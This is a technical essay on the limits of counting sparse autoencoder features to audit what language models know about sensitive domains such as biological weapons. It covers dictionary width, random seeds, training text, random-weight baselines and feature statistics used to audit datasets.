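Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model on questions about invented biographies, which covered six kinds of fact, such as a person's birth city or employer. In an ordinary SAE, each kind of fact had an effective number of features in the hundreds or thousands, depending on the layer. Their method, AlignSAE, adds a second stage of training that reserves one feature for each concept. From the middle layers onwards, this reduced the effective number to about 1.

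The contrast is partly due to how the features are counted. The formula includes every feature that is active on a question about birth cities, even if it is equally active on all other questions, so most of those hundreds of features probably have little to do with birth cities. The paper defines the AlignSAE figure to cover only the six reserved features, so it could not have exceeded six. The result still shows that an ordinary SAE does not tend to give each human concept one feature, as someone would have to assume to read a domain count as a number of concepts. AlignSAE can't supply a better count, because the auditor chooses the number of reserved features.

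### Why rare subjects get no feature

A dictionary that is too small for a subject may have no feature for it at all. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated how often each concept's name appeared in text like the SAE's training data, then checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. Common concepts nearly always had one and rare concepts seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was similar across the four categories, and slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

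$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

A feature is live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, so the number of live features grew much more slowly than dictionary width.

| Width | Dead features | Live features | Frequency needed for an even chance | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 |
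| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million | 11 |

San Francisco's share of all features falls by about two thirds between the smallest dictionary and the largest, but its share of live features ends almost where it started. San Francisco is a single example chosen to illustrate splitting, so other subjects may not follow the same pattern.

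By this rule, a dictionary is likely to miss sensitive concepts that rarely appear in text. If a nerve agent comes up once in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 100 million live features to have an even chance of including it, roughly eight times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had. Most public dictionaries are far smaller. Templeton and colleagues tested the rule only on dictionaries with at least a million features. If it also holds for a dictionary of 16,384, a concept would have to appear about once in 16,000 tokens to have the same chance, and few of the details that worry biosecurity experts are that common in ordinary text.

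A zero count can therefore be unsurprising even for a model that knows a great deal. Suppose a domain consists of ten rare concepts, and each has a 10% chance of getting a feature. The expected count is one, but if the chances are independent, the count will be zero about 35% of the time. A larger dictionary would help, but the amount of training data the SAE needs probably grows in proportion to the number of features.

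The theory proposed by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gives a reason to expect this dependence on frequency. Let $p_i$ be the probability that concept $i$ is active, and rank the concepts from most to least common. Under certain assumptions, including an appropriate L0, they prove that a dictionary with $m$ features recovers concept $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{\sigma(j)}$$

Here $M$ is the total number of concepts, $\sigma(j)$ is the concept ranked $j$-th, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all concepts too rare to be among the top $m$. The guarantee is stricter than necessary, since many more concepts were recoverable in their simulations. Like the rule from Claude, though, it favours concepts that are common in the text, regardless of how dangerous they are. The relevant frequency may be that in the SAE's training text or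 in the model's own. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which, because the texts were so similar.

### Training the same SAE again

An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different features even when every other setting is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then looked for the best one-to-one pairing of the features in the two dictionaries, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

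For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,768, 42% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older SAE design, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, was more consistent.

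Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. A second SAE with a different seed had no similar feature. An auditor counting features related to case law would have included this one when using the first SAE but missed it when using the second.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated the chance that a feature from one would reappear in another. The average was about 75%, although they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and their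 descriptions more often concerned surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

A weapons sorter would reject most descriptions about substrings, so the domain count may vary less than the dictionary as a whole. But unstable features fired on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the features that fired least often tended to have no match. Features for rare subjects are therefore more likely than most to depend on the seed.

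Two dictionaries with low overlap can still give similar totals, since one weapons feature can replace another. Suppose a model's dictionaries have 40 weapons features on average, of which 12 appear every time and the other 28 vary with the seed. If the variable features appear independently, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$, and the difference between two dictionaries' counts has one of about 7.5. A gap of up to 15 features, or two standard deviations, would therefore be unremarkable between two dictionaries for the same model. The gap could be larger if related features tend to appear together.

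The amount of training also affects the count. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, so an auditor who checked only reconstruction quality would have seen little wrong. In one weakly matched pair from another design, the small run's feature was about cancer and other diseases, while the large run's was about mathematical expressions and code.

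### Making counts comparable

To compare models, an auditor must at least train their dictionaries with the same width, L0, SAE design, training text, number of training tokens and other settings. This removes the error in the opening example, but the same settings may not suit both models equally well. If one model has 40 concepts active on a typical token and another has 80, an L0 of 40 would be right for the first and too low for the second. The auditor should therefore check L0 separately for each model, for example with the test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and report whether the comparison changes when each dictionary uses the best L0 for its model.

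Merging near-duplicates, as the count of distinct concepts $K_\tau$ does, helps with simple splitting and could turn the eleven San Francisco features back into one. But it can't recover a concept that the small dictionary missed, and it can't reliably separate compound features. "Releasing anthrax" might merge with "growing anthrax" or with "releasing pesticides", depending on the threshold. If merging reduced the 20 features in the opening example to 18 and the 300 to 60, the large dictionary would still appear to contain more than three times as much about weapons.

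Auditors can also keep only the features that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. A count based on them should vary less between runs. But recurring features tend to be common ones, so the filter could remove the rare and specific features that auditors look for in a weapons audit. It is safer to keep every feature and report how often each one recurs.

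Repeating the count at several widths and with several seeds is the most informative remedy, but it takes the most compute. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several widths, because they expect no single width to suit every task. The auditor can plot the count against width for each model. If one model has more weapons features at every width, and the gap is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of dictionary. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the chosen width, which is not a property of either model. Public collections may not contain the dictionaries needed for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so those SAEs cannot be used to measure the seed's effect.

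When the count is zero, the auditor should report a detection limit, as a chemist does when a test finds no trace of a substance. Finding no features on a subject in the largest Claude dictionary would mean only that the subject probably comes up less than about once in 12 million tokens, or that the SAE happened to miss it. To check whether the model knows about rarer subjects, the auditor would need another method, such as asking the model questions or training a probe on examples of the subject.

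## Whether the count reflects the model or the text it was read on

Common concepts are more likely than rare ones to get a feature, but it is unclear whether they have to be common in the model's training text or in the text researchers later used to train the SAE. An auditor chooses the SAE's text, so if that choice affects which features appear, two auditors could report different domain counts for the same model. When several groups kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's text, the features changed a great deal.

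### Adding text about a domain

Anthropic's interpretability team found few features specific to biological weapons, even in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant features were broader and concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs, according to the team's preliminary notes in *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. In the second dictionary, the most important feature for predicting whether a biology prompt was harmful responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles. The notes give no counts, but a sorter would probably have found more weapons features in the second dictionary, even though Claude itself had not changed.

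This is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a model represents a rare subject, since adding text may take much less compute than training a far larger dictionary. But some of the new features may reflect the style of the added text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used features to classify prompts about biological weapons as harmful or harmless. Adding synthetic text about biology to the SAE's training data improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by people.

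The text used to train an SAE can matter more than some of the model's own training. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of text. One SAE used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used conversations with chatbots. They then tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version from before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

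Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per combination, so some of the gap may be random variation. Still, an auditor who used web text for a base model and conversations for its chat version could easily mistake an effect of the text for an effect of chat training.

Some researchers train SAEs on text from a single domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, to train SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than comparable ones from Gemma Scope. The paper's list of medical SAE features includes infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. Its list for a Gemma Scope SAE includes the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". Both lists are selections, and the medical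 one includes a few generic entries, so they can't serve as domain counts. But sorting all the features by topic would almost certainly show a much higher share of medical features in the medical SAE, even though both SAEs describe the same model.

The Gemma Scope SAEs differed from the medical ones in more than their text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made a more controlled comparison. They started from one general SAE for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 features, and fine-tuned one copy on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related passages from the same web text. They grouped the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency and measured the fraction of each group that was among the ten tokens most strongly promoted by at least one feature. The physics copy covered a significantly higher proportion of the rare tokens, many of which were physics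 terms. Because the model, width and starting point were the same, the extra coverage must have come from the choice of text.

The count also depends on how the auditor introduces the new text. In an informal experiment with school and college textbooks, also on Gemma 2B, fine-tuning a general SAE barely changed its features, and their top passages stayed the same. A labeller would have written the same descriptions, so the domain count would not have changed. A small second SAE, trained to reconstruct what the general one missed, found rarer features that human raters judged more specific to the subject, so adding it could raise the count.

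### Inuit and American topics

Unlike these experiments, a small one on two tiny models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-Neo-125M, counted features by subject. The researcher collected equal numbers of Wikipedia articles for the search terms "inuit" and "american", and shortened the American ones until the two collections were almost exactly the same length. For each model, the researcher trained one SAE on each collection and a third on both together. GPT-3.5 labelled each feature using the 20 words on which it had the highest average activation, and GPT-4 grouped the labels into broader categories.

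The counts from the combined collection tended to fall between those from the separate ones. The researcher had thought the features might add up, and took the result as possible evidence that SAEs overfit their training text. The fixed width of the dictionary may be a simpler explanation. For example, if the Inuit collection gives 60 features on Inuit subjects and the American collection gives 10, an equal mixture will give about 35, provided that a subject gets features in proportion to its share of the text. On either explanation, the count changed with the text, since the model was the same each time.

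The labelling was also uneven. The final categories included "inuit" but not "american", although both words appeared among the features' top words. The researcher suggests the labeller may have treated American subjects as the default, so a feature for American culture became "culture" while one for Inuit culture kept its full name. Nobody can check this, because the grouping step recorded only totals, not which features went into each category. Labels based on 20 isolated words also ignore context, and models this small may represent little about either culture. But if the suggestion is right, a labeller might mention weapons whenever they appear in a feature's passages and leave out more ordinary subjects such as farming, which would inflate a weapons count relative to an agriculture count.

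### Features in networks with random weights

Activations contain information about the input whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how far this alone can produce features with good descriptions. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE. This control differs from that of Paulo and colleagues, who tested a random SAE on a trained model.

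In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well on fuzzing as those from the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word, so a repeated word had different noise each time. Description scores then fell almost to chance.

The noise test suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same numbers whenever a given word appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and the labeller can describe it correctly. If the text often mentions anthrax, a random network could have a feature described as "the word anthrax". A sorter would count it under biological weapons, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve or even sharpen this kind of structure in their input, but they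 leave open which effect matters more.

These results show that an auditor cannot infer learned knowledge from accurate feature descriptions alone. They concern scores rather than domain counts, so they do not establish how many weapons features a random Pythia model would have. Heap and colleagues also stress that the results do not show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

Trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. Let $p_t$ be the fraction of a feature's total activation, across its top passages, that falls on token $t$. The entropy of the feature is

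$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as expected if features there represent ideas that many words can express. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues recommend using measures of abstraction like this one and routinely comparing results against random networks. Entropy is a crude measure, because features in the noise test also had high entropy but no consistent meaning. An auditor should therefore look for features with both high entropy and an accurate description.

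A count can separate trained from random networks if single tokens are not enough to produce a match. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) counted the features of ESM-2 that matched concepts in an annotated protein database, such as binding sites. ESM-2 is a protein language model that reads amino acids as tokens. The trained model had up to 2,548 such features per layer. After they shuffled the weights, no feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The annotations came from a database, so a labeller's habits could not affect this count. A count of weapons features is more vulnerable to single-token matches, because a feature that responds only to the word "anthrax" could be counted as matching the concept. An auditor could reduce this problem by reporting features that respond to a single word separately.

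Even in a trained model, good descriptions do not show that the SAE has divided the activations the way the model does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction. The descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restriction still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees and left the SAE free to learn which inputs activate each feature. When they instead fixed the encoder weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Learning therefore improves the features, but a high average score does not show by how much.

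Their other experiment is more worrying for rare domains. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and many rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

### One corpus and a random baseline

An auditor who compares models should use the same corpus for all of them, both to train the SAEs and to collect the passages that the labeller reads. The corpus needs enough text about the sensitive domain for features to form, preferably written by people. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives another reason to include text about the domain. It derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs satisfied these conditions on their own training text but increasingly failed as the test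 text became less similar to it. An SAE trained on news and recipes may therefore poorly capture how a model represents virology.

The same corpus can suit one model better than another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training SAEs on text that each model had generated. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of the features reappeared when the SAE was retrained with a different random seed, compared with 13–22% for SAEs trained on collections of instructions, which were unlike the model's own training text. But self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text, and it would give every model a different corpus. A shared web corpus is better for an audit, with a second shared corpus to check that the ranking of models holds.

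Bricken and colleagues found that the SAE's text should match the model's training text in whether it marks who is speaking. A base model and its chat version therefore need different formats, so the auditor should test both models with both formats.

The auditor can repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights to find out how many features the text can produce without any learning. Heap and colleagues randomised everything in one version and kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) in another. The count from the fully random version measures what the text contributes. The count from the version with trained embeddings also includes what the model has learned about individual words.

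Suppose a trained model has 60 weapons features and its fully random copy has 25. Up to 25 of the 60 might then have appeared without any training. The model may still have learned more than 35, because it may use its feature for the word "anthrax", for example, in ways that a random network can't. But if the random copy had 55, the count of 60 would be almost no evidence of learning.

### Comparing changes between domains

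Even on a fixed corpus, a count can rise for reasons unrelated to the domain. For example, further training might make a model's activations richer in general, so that its SAE finds more features on every subject. Economists often deal with this kind of problem by comparing changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure how much language models memorise. They measured how much better a Pythia model became at predicting a batch of passages after training on them, then subtracted its improvement over the same period on passages it had never trained on.

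For a domain count, the auditor can compare the sensitive domain with harmless domains that are similar in size and in how often they appear in the corpus. If $C_s$ is the count for the sensitive domain and $\bar{C}_h$ is the average count for the harmless ones, the estimate is

$$\Delta = \left(C_s^{\text{after}} - C_s^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar{C}_h^{\text{after}} - \bar{C}_h^{\text{before}}\right)$$

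The following figures are invented.

| Domain | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 40 | 66 | +26 |
| Plant diseases | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Food safety | 38 | 48 | +10 |
| Industrial chemistry | 44 | 61 | +17 |

The harmless domains gained an average of 10 features, so $\Delta$ is 26 − 10 = 16. Percentages give nearly the same answer. The harmless total grew by 23%, from 132 to 162, and at that rate the weapons domain would have reached about 49 features, 17 fewer than it actually did. Percentages are safer when the domains differ in size, because a harmless domain of 400 features that grew by 20% would gain 80 and inflate the average being subtracted.

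An excess of 16 features is weak evidence here. If each count varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 when the SAE is retrained, $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 + 50/3} \approx 8.2$, so the excess is only about two standard deviations. The auditor can also rank the domains by their change. Even if nothing distinguished weapons from the other three domains, weapons would have the largest rise one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 harmless domains.

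The subtraction removes any influence that changes all the counts equally. With a fixed corpus, the features that the text would produce even in a random network should also largely cancel, since they are present both before and after. The sensitive and harmless counts can start at different levels, but the method requires that they would have changed by the same amount without the training in question, a condition Lesci and colleagues call parallel trends. The "before" model must also predate the relevant training.

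Domain counts can violate parallel trends even when the auditor carefully matches the domains, because subjects with many named subdivisions tend to gain features faster than others. The auditor can check for this by counting features in the same domains in a narrow and a wide dictionary for one unchanged model. If the weapons domain gains more features than the harmless domains in this comparison too, part of $\Delta$ probably comes from the dictionary.

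Learning can also spread between domains. A model trained on text about dangerous viruses might learn about food safety too, which would raise the harmless average and make $\Delta$ too small. More distant comparison domains, such as architecture or sport, would reduce this problem, but they are less likely to follow the same trend as weapons.

Safety training adds features for recognising dangerous requests. Harmless domains such as plant diseases and food safety have no equivalent features, so no choice of harmless domains can correct for the addition. The auditor would have to read the passages that activate the new features and count separately the features that respond to requests the model should refuse.

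## Feature statistics used to audit datasets

Researchers also count features to learn about text instead of models. They run two collections of documents through one fixed model, which doesn't need to have written either, and list the features that fire in more documents of one collection than of the other. This method closely resembles a domain count and has done well in tests with known answers. Its success doesn't necessarily support counting features to audit models, because here the counts are used to compare texts.

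### From activations to a ranked list

Jiang, Sun and colleagues built a toolkit around this idea, which they describe in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire. For each document $d$ and feature $i$, they find the feature's highest activation on any token $t$ and keep only whether it is above zero:

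$$b_i(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t f_i(x_t) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The feature's frequency $p_i$ in a collection is the fraction of documents for which $b_i(d) = 1$. The features with the largest differences between collections $A$ and $B$ go to the top of the list:

$$\Delta_i = p_i(A) - p_i(B)$$

A language model writes new descriptions for the top 200 features and merges them into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response asks the user for more context". A second language model, acting as a judge, then checks every document for each property. The final figure is the difference in how often the judge finds the property, so a badly described feature can lead to a false hypothesis but can't make it look true.

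Document length can distort the ranking. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability 0.1%, it will fire at least once in about 18% of 200-token documents and 63% of 1,000-token documents. Almost every feature will therefore seem more common in a collection of longer documents, unless the auditor matches the lengths.

Results also depend on how a feature's activations are pooled across tokens. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, sum a feature's activations over all tokens and mark it as present if the sum exceeds 1. This worked well for classifying jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. When they kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token before summing, converting the sums to ones and zeros could make the classifiers worse.

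### What the toolkit found

Jiang and colleagues first tested the ranking on known differences between film genres and between 13 tones of voice. GPT-5 scored, from 0 to 1, how well the top five features matched the true difference. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. Giving both collections to GPT-5 and asking for the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE had no clear advantage on simple comparisons.

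The SAE did better when there were many models to compare. On 1,000 chat prompts, the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other models and found that it asked for more context about 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. They tested the SAE against two procedures in which a language model compared responses to the same prompt, then summarised or clustered the differences. The SAE's hypotheses showed larger differences on average, and the judge confirmed more of them. But one of the other procedures also revealed Grok-4's habit of inviting further conversation, with almost the same gap. When the researchers compared only two sets of responses, the SAE's hypotheses together covered about as much of what was distinctive as the other procedures' hypotheses did, or slightly less.

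The SAE was also cheaper, because the reader processes each response once and the result can serve every later comparison.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| One model and its fine-tuned version | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without an added prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

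The toolkit can also find pairs of features that tend to occur in the same documents. It measures this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs of features with dissimilar descriptions, which rules out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They planted ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and the method found it. A language model searching for such combinations was unreliable. Given ten batches of 1,000 texts, with 1% planted, it found the Croatian combination in one batch and slang in baseball texts in all ten.

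For the other two tasks, clustering and retrieval, the main baselines were dense embeddings, whose individual numbers have no readable meaning. Dense embeddings grouped solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or time. The SAE, restricted to features about reasoning, grouped them by how the writer explained the steps. For a query seeking text in which a model is stuck in a loop, a dense embedding returned text about loops, while the SAE returned text that repeated itself. The strongest baseline was a dense embedding with search phrases added by a language model. The SAE clearly beat it on three of six collections, roughly matched it on two and did worse on one.

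Some of the SAE's worst retrieval results were on sensitive material. Its mean average precision was 0.063 for sexually explicit passages, against 0.436 for that rival, and 0.176 against 0.462 for hostile language. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions, which Jiang and colleagues suggest may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. That could explain the poor results, although at least one feature for erotic writing remained. A count of weapons features in this dictionary might therefore reflect Goodfire's filtering more than what Llama has learned.

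### From training data to behaviour

The toolkit's most useful result for a safety auditor came from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with features for "hope" in the response, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase, which the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used. Tulu 3 also used it for some programming questions, mainly those with several parts and a named character.

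In this case, a dataset audit led to a correct conclusion about what a model had learned. But the features only helped to decide where to look, and the evidence came from the model's answers. An auditor could similarly search training data for passages on pathogens and then test the model on the subjects they cover, without counting any of the model's own features.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* describes a similar audit of preference data, which developers use to train models on people's choices between two responses. Users of the comparison site LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This result supports the audit's diagnosis more strongly than a list of plausible features would, because changing the data had the expected effect.

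### Turning features into tested hypotheses

The toolkit's judge reads the same documents that produced the ranking, so it can confirm differences that arose by chance. Suppose 10,000 features each have a 10% chance of firing in any document from either collection, and the auditor draws 1,000 documents from each. Roughly 130 features will be at least 3 points more frequent in the first sample by luck. A judge reading those documents would confirm many of these differences, because the subjects really are more common in that sample. Grok-4's 46-point gap is far too large to be luck, but Jiang and colleagues accepted any difference above 1 point as valid.

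HypotheSAEs, a method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It tests each hypothesis on new text. To compare two collections of documents, an auditor can use the collection each document came from as the outcome.

One method trains a small SAE, with about 1,000 features, on embeddings of the documents. It then picks the 20 features that best predict the outcome, using a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. GPT-4o describes these features, and a cheaper model marks which held-out documents contain each described concept. A second regression tests whether the marked concepts predict the outcome, with a significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to allow for the 20 tests.

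Of 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 passed, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. For example, headlines got more clicks if they mentioned surprise or shock, and fewer if they included a question to the reader. Analysing the Congress speeches cost $1.29, compared with $11.02 and $69.92 for the two rival methods that relied most on language models.

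Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a poor description can weaken a finding. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature fires on a document, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the document contains the described concept, and $Y$ be the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1. The separation score is the difference in average outcome between documents with and without the feature:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\right|$$

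$S(\hat{Z})$ is the same difference for the concept, and it satisfies

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Precision is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and recall is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. If both are 0.8, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of documents, the concept's score can be lower than the feature's by at most 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. A feature score of 0.40 therefore guarantees a concept score of at least 0.19, but a feature score of 0.20 doesn't guarantee a positive concept score. The significant headline concepts scored between 0.09 and 0.26, so in practice the audit has to rely mainly on the held-out test.

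Later methods extend this template. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while controlling for other variables, so an auditor could use it to remove the effect of document length. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes formal tests for a very large set of concepts instead of a short list.

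### Why this does not validate a model audit

In a dataset audit the documents are the sample and the dictionary is a fixed instrument. In a model audit the features are both.

| | Dataset audit | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two collections of text | Two models, or two versions of one |
| Instrument | One reader and one dictionary for both sides | Usually a separate dictionary for each model |
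| Sample | Documents | Features |
| Way to get more data | Read more documents | Train more dictionaries |
| Result | How often each feature fires | How many features a domain has |

Auditing a model by counting its labelled features is a little like comparing two towns' interest in health by counting the health questions on questionnaires written separately for each town. Interviewing more residents with the same questionnaires wouldn't change the counts.

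Tests on text can show that a dictionary's features detect a subject, but a dictionary that passes every such test can still give an arbitrary domain count. Suppose that 10% of the documents in one collection are about weapons and none in the other are. One dictionary has a single broad weapons feature, which fires in all of those documents. Another has twenty narrow features, each of which fires in a different twentieth of those documents. If the auditor counts the documents in which any weapons feature fires, both dictionaries give the correct difference of 10 points, but the domain count is 1 in the first dictionary and 20 in the second.

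*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses an intermediate design to study small Gemma models deliberately trained to have a particular quirk. It selects up to 150 features that are most active on ordinary prompts, or whose activation on them rose most relative to the base model, and measures the fraction whose descriptions are relevant to the quirk. The auditor can draw more prompts, as in a dataset audit, but the fraction still depends on how finely the dictionary divides the quirk into features. A domain count from a dictionary shared between models, like the one Wu and Che use, would have the same limitation.

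Some safeguards from dataset audits also apply to counting features, including the correction for multiple testing. Held-out documents help check feature descriptions, but testing the count requires held-out dictionaries. The equivalent of the independent judge would be a measurement of the model's knowledge that doesn't use the SAE.

### Known and unknown concepts

The success of dataset audits fits Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't name the concept in advance and uses the SAE to find it, even if it turns out to be an ordinary idea such as surprise. Acting on a known concept means using the SAE to detect, promote or remove a concept the researcher has already chosen.

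There are two proposed reasons why SAEs do poorly with known concepts. Features only approximately reconstruct the activations, so a classifier that uses features has less information than one that uses the activations directly. And a simple prompt is often enough to make a model write about a given subject. In one evaluation with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. SAEs also gave negative results in an attempt to make a model forget knowledge relevant to biosecurity.

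Unreliable features can still be useful for discovering patterns in a dataset, because a person can check the result. If a feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, a researcher can mark the headlines that mention surprise and test the claim without using the feature again. But when the same feature is used as a detector, every headline it misses is an error in the output.

The division is not absolute, since Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features beat classifiers built on the model's activations at detecting harmful text, a known-concept task. They combined features from the whole text but took activations only from its last token, so part of the advantage may come from this difference in pooling. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may improve at such tasks. Their positive examples also include HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers developed. Even so,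 their point about checking seems right and doesn't depend on SAEs losing every comparison.

Counting the features in a domain named in advance, such as "biological weapons", is mostly a known-concept task. The auditor supplies the concept and uses features to detect what the model represents. Each missed or wrongly described feature changes the total, and the error remains unless the auditor adds a step to correct it. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model represents a particular pathogen would likely do better with a probe trained on examples.

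The features are more useful for finding domains that nobody named. An auditor could group all the descriptions by subject, look for groups that seem out of place, and question the model about each one. A false lead would take some time to check but would not end up in the conclusions. Deciding which groups deserve attention is difficult, since a single model's dictionary has no outcome to predict and no second collection to compare with. The auditor could compare it with a reference model's dictionary, but many of the leads would then come from differences between the dictionaries.

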